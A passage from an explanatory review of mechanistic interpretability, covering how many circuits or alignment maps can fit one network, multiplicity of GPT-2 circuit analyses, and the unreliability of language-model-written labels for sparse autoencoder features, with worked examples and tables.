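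These are toy tasks, and large language models do much more with their neurons. That could reduce the number of competing explanations, as adding gates did here. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but they argue that someone would have to show why it goes away. They also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation solves it, since an entirely different circuit may need only one more neuron.

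### Any network and any algorithm

In these searches, each step of an algorithm had to match a neuron or a group of neurons. Researchers who study larger networks often allow more freedom. They first pass a layer's activations through an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns them into a list of numbers of the same length. They replace some entries in this list with those from the source run, then reverse the map and let the network continue. In a method called distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

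Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, given five assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes.

- *Countable inputs.* The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- *Distinct activations.* Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
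- *Reachable outputs.* In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- *Compatible order.* The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- *Correct answers.* The network already solves the task.

The proof covers interventions that copy in values which actual inputs could have produced. Roughly, it works because different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations and compute any quantity the algorithm uses. After the copy, the map must supply the network with a pattern of activations. Some pattern leads to each output, so the map can supply one that produces the algorithm's answer. The map performs the algorithm's computation, just as the interpreter's rule did the counting for the device with a paper tape. The theorem raises the worry about Searle's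 wall again, this time for methods that researchers use.

The result does not apply to the staircase network because (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activations in its middle layer, which violates the second assumption. Trained networks seldom discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep every input distinct.

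### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps, since a theorem that they exist doesn't show that anyone can find them. One task, called indirect object identification, used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal quantity, which records whether the two names appear in the same order in the completed second sentence as in the first. If they do, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first.

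Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers. Only the two largest tested had learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with all of them. The alignment was perfect for copies of every size with random weights, even though these copies can't solve the task and so don't meet the theorem's last assumption.

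The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complicated map reached near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

On another task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Whether the network seemed to compare the items in particular layers depended on the kind of map used. The two comparisons were easy to find with linear maps in the early layers but much harder to find in the third. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complicated map also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

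Not every alignment worked in practice. For an algorithm that stores the first item and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small, since the network did seem to keep the item.

The maps also failed a stricter held-out test. The ordinary test sentences were new but could include names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on a separate set of names, accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had learned to handle particular names rather than a general rule, and that testing on new names is a practical way to catch some empty alignments. But a map that passes on new names may still fail on some other kind of sentence. A comment in the forum discussion *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives a general construction.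 For any finite list of test inputs on which an algorithm describes a network, there is another network that gives the same outputs on all of them but no longer fits the algorithm once one more input is added.

### What could justify a linear map

The usual reply to the theorem is to restrict the map, most often to linear functions. A linear map can't compute XOR from two separate inputs, so it can't carry out an entire algorithm by itself. But the restriction needs a reason, because the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

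One possible reason for choosing a linear map is that networks do store information linearly. The evidence for this is mixed. Many successful methods rely on it, but Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored in other ways. It would also be circular to assume linear storage when choosing the map and then treat the resulting alignment as support for it. Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps followed the Pythia model's progress more closely than nonlinear ones did. They said this inclined them towards the linear view, but that they could not turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so they too may have been performing part of the task themselves.

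A better reason to prefer simple maps is that a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations before it, so the next layer can extract a linearly stored quantity in one step. If a map needs many layers of its own to find a quantity, the network would probably need several more layers to use it. The network may have those layers, though, so linearity isn't a sharp boundary.

The cipher examples suggest the same preference for simpler maps, since a nonlinear map with thousands of adjustable numbers is like a very long key. By this argument, researchers should report how complicated a map had to be along with how well it scored. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against score. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same debate about probes, and advise deciding case by case.

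A strict rule also has a drawback. For Othello, it would have rejected the labels "black" and "white", and their failure was informative only because someone then tried "mine" and "theirs".

Restrictions can also come from the subject matter. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a conference contribution that cites Sutter and colleagues, proposes taking candidate quantities from linguistic theory, for example from the rule in some languages that the vowels of a word must match. This narrows the choice of algorithm and gives independent reasons for it, but doesn't by itself limit what the map can compute. A complicated map could presumably still fit an established linguistic rule to a random network.

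### Comparing networks without naming what they do

If several interpretations fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying which one. Sun and Toneva (2026) call this *interpretive equivalence* in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

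Researchers cannot list every such network, so they sample. They make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect its performance on the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. To compare two networks, they test whether one network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's, measuring similarity by how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant should be the closer match only about half the time.

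For example, ten rounds compare each network ten times, for a total of 20 comparisons. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the variants win 10 of them, 0.5 if they win 15, and 0 if they win all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and compiled them into transformers. Four of the programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected broad similarities in how the programs work.

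Sun and Toneva then compared language models on the Juana and Kristi task. Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models use one circuit for it and the Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the result to one many times larger. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not fully explain.

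The method does not require choosing labels, but it depends on other choices. Sun and Toneva made the variants of the language models by changing only components outside the circuits reported in earlier studies, although Méloux and colleagues had found that a network can have many perfect circuits. The comparison of activations also assumes that only linear differences can be ignored. A high score is therefore good evidence that two networks are alike under those assumptions, but it does not establish what either network is doing.

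### One model and thousands of defensible analyses

Méloux and colleagues showed that many circuits can pass the same test. In practice, researchers also use different tests. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the reported circuit depends on choices that a competent analyst could defend.

The question arose from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of their algorithms. If two analysts study the same system with the same software, their reports should be compatible.

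Mahale studied GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification, and varied seven choices.

- the rule for finding important connections
- the way of switching a component off
- the altered sentences used for comparison
- the score for judging a circuit
- the threshold that the circuit has to reach
- the wording of the prompts
- the random selection of prompts

Every option came from published software. Combining them gave 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Mahale recorded the plan before the main run. It included a fixed program that turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how widely the circuit is spread. The results contained nine different statements.

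In this analysis, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections found in either. The most common statement, made in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour was in the early layers and the circuit was widely spread. The next most common, made in 28.5 per cent, was that the behaviour was in the late layers and the circuit was sparse.

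| What the comparison holds fixed | Chance that two analyses give different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The score for judging a circuit | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Agreeing on the score reduced disagreement more than agreeing on any of the other six choices, but most pairs still disagreed. The last row is the fairest test of whether analysts would locate the behaviour in different places, because large and small circuits can differ in spread without contradicting each other. In that row, more than a quarter of pairs disagreed about the layers. The analyses did pick up something real, since random circuits of the same sizes disagreed more often, at 38.2 per cent.

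Mahale tested whether different circuits did the same job by comparing which sentences each pair of circuits got right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, but two circuits with similar overall accuracy would agree about that often by chance. After correcting for chance, the agreement was 0.015, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By this measure, the circuits were not interchangeable parts of one mechanism.

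The study has one author and covers one model and one task, and 52.3 per cent of the analyses produced no usable circuit. The failures were uneven: one of the four scores was used in a quarter of the planned analyses but in about half of those that produced a usable circuit. The exact percentages may therefore change a good deal with another model or a different mix of methods.

Recording the plan in advance would not have helped a single analyst with this problem, because each of the 7,561 analyses could have been somebody's recorded plan, followed honestly. Mahale proposes that anyone filing such an explanation declare the range of defensible choices and report what share of them supports the claim. The most common statement in this study would fail even the loosest suggested threshold, 80 per cent.

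### One true explanation, or several useful ones

Some researchers hold that a network has one correct explanation, even if current methods can't identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the *ur-explanation*, an ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs. They also accept that the best explanation for a reader depends on that reader's concepts and purposes. For example, someone who wants a rough way to steer a model needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

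The XOR networks give this view some support. The neuron that could be read as "not both" or "neither" has three levels of activity, and a description that reports all three removes the need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring explanations to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever they leave out. However, an explanation that leaves nothing out is close to a copy of the network. The full list of weights is unique, but it is what researchers wanted to simplify, and each way of simplifying it again involves a choice.

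The pragmatic alternative is that several explanations can be acceptable, as long as each one lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues objected that interventions from distributed alignment search may work through normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanations still allowed prediction and control. Both groups could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation. Physics also has theories that make identical predictions in different terms, such as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics.

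That comparison suits explanations that agree about every possible intervention, like the XOR formulas that only exchange yes and no, but not explanations that have merely agreed so far. Sutter and colleagues' maps controlled the outputs of random networks perfectly on familiar names and failed on new ones, so successful control within a test set is a poor guide to what will happen outside it. The comparison also doesn't fit two analysts who disagree about layers. An engineer who wanted to change how GPT-2 chooses between Juana and Kristi would start at opposite ends of the model depending on which analyst's report they had read.

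## Labels written by language models for features found in training

Mahale began each analysis with a known task, choosing between two names, and looked for the parts of GPT-2 that perform it. Researchers who don't know in advance which tasks or concepts matter can instead split a model's activations into features and then ask what each feature stands for. The sparse autoencoders they use typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*), far too many for people to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels and usually have language models check them too.

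### From activations to a scored label

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations that a language model produces while reading a large body of text.
2. For each feature, collect the passages on which it is most active.
3. Give these passages to another language model, which writes a short label for whatever they have in common.
4. Give the label, without the activations, to a language model that predicts where the feature will be active in a set of passages.
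5. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity and calculate a score.

In the first step, the sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give a common form of the loss that training minimises:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × sum of the feature activations

The second term favours sparseness, which is why the staircase network's two neurons were merged into one dictionary entry. For the activation (1, 1), separate directions for the two neurons give a sum of 2, while a single direction of length 1 pointing towards (1, 1) gives 1.41. If λ is 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.14, so training favours the combined feature. Some newer designs keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. In either case, the training does not take meaning into account.

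*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for automatically labelling single neurons and scoring the labels. GPT-4 labelled about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, then used each label to simulate the neuron's activations on passages of text. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. OpenAI acknowledged when it announced the method that most of the labels scored poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, had labels that scored at least 0.8.

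*Detection scoring*, now common, replaces the simulated activation with a yes-or-no prediction. A language model reads the label and a mixed set of passages, then picks out those in which it predicts the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each feature. Their labels scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored below 0.62; guessing would score about 0.5. How good a label looks can change completely with the population of texts used to test it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) defines the detection score relative to a stated population and criticises other scoring methods for leaving the population unclear.

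### Why a good score can mislead for a rare feature

Suppose a language model, given a feature's label, accepts 90 per cent of the passages that activate the feature and 2 per cent of those that don't. The test uses 10 passages that activate the feature and 15 random ones that don't. On average, the model accepts 9 of the 10 and 0.3 of the 15, so about 97 per cent of the passages it accepts activate the feature. This percentage is the label's *precision*, and the 90 per cent is its *recall*.

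Now suppose that in ordinary text the feature is active on 1 token in 10,000. In a million tokens, it is active on 100, and the model accepts 90 of them. The model also accepts 2 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 19,998 tokens. The feature is active on only 90 of the 20,088 tokens the model accepts, so the precision is about 0.4 per cent. The label and the model's two error rates are the same as before, and only the share of tokens on which the feature is active has changed.

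*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), a paper about predicting rare events in general, gives the formula. If p is the share of cases in which the feature is active, then:

precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate)

Real features differ in how often they are active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that reappeared in nearly every training run on GPT-2 were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, while those that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18 per cent. Using these averages and the invented error rates in the formula gives the following results.

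| How often the feature is active | Precision of the label |
|---|---|
| 10 cases in 25 | 96.8% |
| 0.44% of cases | 16.6% |
| 0.18% of cases | 7.5% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 0.4% |

A small test is unlikely to reveal the problem. A model with a false acceptance rate of 2 per cent has a 74 per cent chance of accepting none of the 15 random passages. If the feature is active in 1 case in 10,000, the model must wrongly accept no more than about 1 in 11,000 inactive cases for at least half of its acceptances to be correct.

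One remedy is to report the error rates separately, since they don't depend on the proportion of active cases. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but cover several layers at once. However, the false acceptance rate still depends on which inactive passages the researchers choose. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". The label "the name Tom" is too broad, but it would still get a perfect score, because it covers every active case and random inactive passages seldom contain "Tom".

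In an informal check for the same paper, language models turned some of the labels into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their feature's activity almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A search pattern is a stricter interpretation than an English phrase because a computer can apply it exactly, so nobody has to judge whether a new case fits. But it works best for features that follow spelling or wording, because most topics are hard to capture in a search pattern.

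### One neuron with several meanings

The passages collected in the second step also depend on which texts researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), two years before researchers began using GPT-4 to label neurons. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model, and read the ten sentences from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron. The top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer had a different clear theme in each of three collections.

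| Collection | Sentences searched | Theme of the top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | What a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, starting with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

A researcher with only the Quora questions could have labelled the neuron "questions about song meanings" and confirmed the label on held-out Quora questions. Those questions would not have exposed the error because they came from the same narrow collection.

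Two people looked for themes in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had picked each set. Both found a theme in 80 per cent of the sets picked using a single neuron and in 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. They also both found one in 82 per cent of the sets picked using a random direction, which mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. A clear theme is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of the network, since random directions have themes just as often. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different themes across the text collections.

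Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the farthest sentences in different collections come from different parts of it. Some of the structure did carry over between collections. In 27 per cent of the neuron-word pairs checked in the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. The figure was 23 per cent in the question-answering passages, and 7.4 per cent of pairs showed such a trend in both.

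*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one specific next token, which are more likely to behave the same way in every context. It also draws its examples from a varied dataset, with at least two sources for every neuron reported. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations all come from one kind of text.

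### Testing the best labels on GPT-2

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8 under Bills and colleagues' method. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them.

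The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the examples their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 per cent of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. This test is a harder test of precision than the original score because it starts with examples the label covers, which may not appear in random text. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of finding one among five random passages is about 0.5 per cent, so the mistaken label would almost always get a perfect score.

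Among the 300 labels, the original scores had almost no correlation with the results of the new test (−0.1). All the labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect, but the result still means that a score in that range is not a reason to trust a label.

The researchers then used interchange interventions to test whether the labelled neurons affected how the model used the concept. For example, if a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into one on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Their actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. They changed groups of neurons within a layer, choosing them by label, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

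Picking neurons by label worked about as well as picking them at random, except for labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Picking them by activation worked much better than either. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by activation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, so relevant neurons existed, but the labels did not help researchers find them. Researchers found no single neuron in any task that could change the model's answer by itself, which suggests that single neurons were poor units to label, however good the labels.

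Another problem is that vague labels are hard to refute, because a defender can choose the broad or narrow reading depending on the result. More than 30 per cent of Bills and colleagues' labels include the phrase "related to", and others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether this second label predicts activity on a question mark. Because of this vagueness, Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language.

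The audit covered neurons in one old model, with labels written in 2023. Later studies have found similar faults in labels for sparse autoencoder features, even though these features are usually better units than neurons, and newer models write better labels.

### The same meaning in another script

A label that names a topic should be accurate whatever language the text is in. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A simple rule converts one script into the other, so researchers can change the script without changing the words.

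Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from a professionally translated collection and added reworded versions, which native speakers checked. The model was Gemma-3-27B, and the labels came from Neuronpedia, a widely used online directory of features. Karne selected features whose labels described content rather than wording or spelling and that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

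| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In layer 53, the features missed the meaning about four times as often in Serbian (averaged over both scripts) as in reworded English. One feature labeled "political leaders" responded to a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. A person relying on that label to monitor Serbian text could not have predicted this failure from the label.

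Part of the gap between languages arises because Karne chose features that were already active on English and Russian, so he says the differences between languages are upper bounds. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem, and there the miss rate in layer 53 was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text most common in the model's training data. This fits the order of the results, but he had no direct evidence about the training data.

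The features tracked more than spelling. Karne found that an English sentence and a reworded Russian version shared, on average, 39 per cent of all the features active on either sentence, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated sentences. The labels often named something the feature responds to but left out where that response stops. Labels from two different language models had the same pattern of misses, so better wording from the same passages would probably not have helped. Karne proposes collecting the passages from several languages. He expects the same weakness in newer methods that describe a whole activation in free text.

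### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Labels written from the passages that most strongly activate a feature describe its input. Researchers can also label a feature by its output, meaning its effect on what the model does next. A feature that is active on the word "Eiffel" and makes "Tower" more likely could have the input label "the word Eiffel" and the output label "promotes the word Tower". Both would be correct, but researchers would use the input label to predict when the feature will be active and the output label to predict what will happen if someone amplifies the feature or switches it off.

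A label can describe precisely which inputs activate a feature even if the feature hardly affects the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage method meant to separate claims about what activates a feature from claims about how the feature affects the output.

1. Write down the hypotheses and what would count for or against them.
2. Extract candidate features.
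3. Intervene on the candidates to see whether they affect the output.
4. Repeat the tests on different kinds of input.
5. Measure how often the features would give false alarms or miss errors in practical use.

Munigety tried the method on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences with the right name, as in the Juana and Kristi example. A sparse autoencoder trained for this task produced features that responded strongly to one name when it was the correct answer. Before the experiments, Munigety had listed three possible results of removing such features: the model might fail, its confidence might drop somewhat, or nothing might change.

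The model normally scored the correct name 3.73 points higher than the wrong one, and removing one feature lowered the score for its name by about 0.7 points. With fifteen features removed at once, the model still got 98 per cent of the prompts right. The more exclusively a feature responded to one name, the less effect it tended to have on the output (correlation −0.56). A researcher who picked features by how cleanly they matched a label would therefore have tended to pick features with less effect.

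When Munigety changed the names or wording in the prompts, the features often stayed active but lost much of their effect. So an input label could pass a held-out test on reworded prompts while an output label for the same feature failed it. This single-author study tested one very small model on one task, so it can't show how common this is.

A third kind of test checks which features a monitor relies on. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, language models that can take actions such as calling other software. A probe reads sparse autoencoder features just before each action and predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and a language model labels some of the most important features for human auditors. Tatsat and Shater set top features to zero and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. As they point out, this doesn't show that those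 features cause the agent to act; showing that would require changing the features while the model is running.

### Labels that agents test and revise

Han and colleagues' SAGE replaces the single labelling step with a series of experiments. The system starts with four possible labels for a feature. For each one, GPT-5 writes a new text that should activate the feature if the label is right. The system runs the text through the model and measures the result. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the label, or keeps it and tries a different test.

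In one example, Neuronpedia's label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Tests designed around this label found no activation on "won't" or "don't", and SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't". The original label was too broad in the same way as "the name Tom".

Han and colleagues compared the two sources of labels on ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. They measured how often a text written from the label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activity on held-out text. The averages below cover the twelve combinations of model and layer.

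| Source of labels | Texts written from the label | Predictions on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| SAGE | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The improvement was much larger on the measure that resembles the task used in refinement. That measure also favours narrow labels, because a label that describes one reliable trigger can score well even if it leaves out everything else that activates the feature. The smaller gain in prediction is a better guide to how much more the new labels explain.

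*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a similar system that tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that shouldn't, then ranks the competing labels by seven measures. After up to four rounds of revision, one of the revised labels ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

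These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because up to four revised labels competed against one original. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. Individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the original label referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while all four revisions correctly specified that the text had to be informal French. For another feature, labels about computer code did roughly as well as labels about medical research, so the system reported several meanings instead of one.

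These systems still assign labels after the fact, but they write each label before producing the texts that test it, so each round is a small held-out test. Once a system revises a label to fit the result, that test is no longer held-out for the new version. The final label must therefore still be tested on new texts, preferably ones written by a different system.

### Tracing a bad label to its source

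A low score may mean that the language model wrote a bad label for a sensible feature, or that no short label could fit the feature. DECODE, a visual tool by Kim and colleagues, helps researchers tell which has happened. Three language models label each feature independently, three measures score the labels, and a researcher then works through three stages.

- *Is the feature a sensible unit?* The researcher looks for pairs of similar features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two features that respond to different mathematical terms with no discernible reason for the split.
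- *Do the labels fit?* If they capture what the active passages share, the feature counts as well explained.
- *What went wrong?* The labels may have missed a pattern in the wording, such as a shared word ending, or in the context, such as a topic or tone. Alternatively, the passages may have nothing in common.

The researcher judges a few features by hand, and a classifier learns from these judgements to sort the rest. Kim and colleagues tried the tool on 16,384 features with three experts. Sorting failures by cause is useful because a missed pattern needs only a new label, while an arbitrary split needs a new sparse autoencoder.

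The tool treats agreement among the three language models as a sign that a label is reliable. Kim and colleagues recognise that the models could share a bias, so they also use several scores. But models given the same active passages will all miss whatever those passages leave out. In Karne's study, the two models gave the "political leaders" feature nearly identical labels that both left out Serbian Cyrillic.

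The way a network's activity is divided into features can cause errors that look like labelling errors. Paulo and Belrose describe an effect that Chanin and colleagues discovered, in which a feature for words starting with L is inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for "lion" is active instead. The passages that activate the L feature most strongly would all contain words starting with L, so a language model would naturally give it that label, and only a test on "lion" would reveal the exception.

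Labels can also be too general to tell features apart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 human-labeled features and finds that one description can apply to several of them. It proposes scoring a label by whether it distinguishes its feature from similar ones. It predicts that machine-written labels overlap more often but does not measure this. Some overlap may be harmless, since a model can represent the same concept in several layers.

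### Another training run, another list of features

The list of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends partly on chance, because training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the random seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired features across the two runs so that the features in each pair were as similar as possible.

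They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, for both the direction that detects the feature and the one that rebuilds the activation. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so this was a fairly generous standard.

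By this standard, two sparse autoencoders trained on the small model Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42 per cent of them. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders with more features overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

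Earlier studies had found that the seed mattered less. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training as robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite reports that more than 90 per cent of features on GPT-2 were shared across seeds. They note that those sparse autoencoders were smaller and used a different design, which also gave more overlap in their own tests. The amount of overlap therefore depends on choices researchers make before training.

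Shared features had better label scores on average, but a high score does not show that a feature is shared. One unshared feature, labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other run responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second sparse autoencoder would not have found this feature or known it was missing. Even networks with random weights can yield features with plausible labels. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model uses.

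According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found that features also change with the size of the dictionary, and argued that features are not standard units of analysis. A broad feature in a small dictionary may become several specific features in a larger one. Researchers choose the size in advance, but usually without knowing which concepts it will merge or split.

A study by Gerasimov and colleagues complicates the conclusion that the missing features are mere noise. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and counted how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

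Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11.3 per cent of labels for stable ones. "Phrase" was more common in labels for stable features, appearing in 32.0 per cent of them compared with 4.1 per cent for unstable features. Given only the label, GPT-5 correctly identified which group a feature belonged to 88 per cent of the time.

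The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run may have divided that region along different directions, as two surveyors might map the same field with grids at different angles. If so, the region is a better candidate for interpretation than any single feature within it, because labelling each feature separately would mean interpreting an arbitrary division of the region.

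Gerasimov and colleagues also built new sparse autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often, and after brief further training these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Researchers can therefore make the list of features depend less on the seed while losing little accuracy. But all 96 runs in the main experiment used the same design, dictionary size and layer, so features may recur because of those choices as well as GPT-2 itself. Similarly, NETtalk's three networks all separated vowels from consonants partly because they shared an output code.

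## Descriptions of a single internal state in free text

A feature's label has to fit every time the feature is active, and the list of features can change with the random seed. Other methods skip the features and use words to describe the whole activation at one layer and one token.

### Reading an activation as the next word

The simplest of these methods is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model's last step normally turns the final layer's activation into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and the highest-scoring tokens are taken as the reading of that activation.

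In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "Paris" and "Rome". The final activation is (3, 1), where the first number is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "Rome", so the model outputs "Paris". The layer before holds the same information in reverse order, as (1, 3), and the last layer swaps the numbers. The logit lens decodes that earlier activation as "Rome", although the model is about to output "Paris".

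The logit lens uses the vocabulary that the model's designers fixed before training, so the interpreter doesn't choose the labels. But an earlier layer may not arrange its information the way the last layer does. The lens also always ranks some token first, even if the layer holds nothing a word could express.

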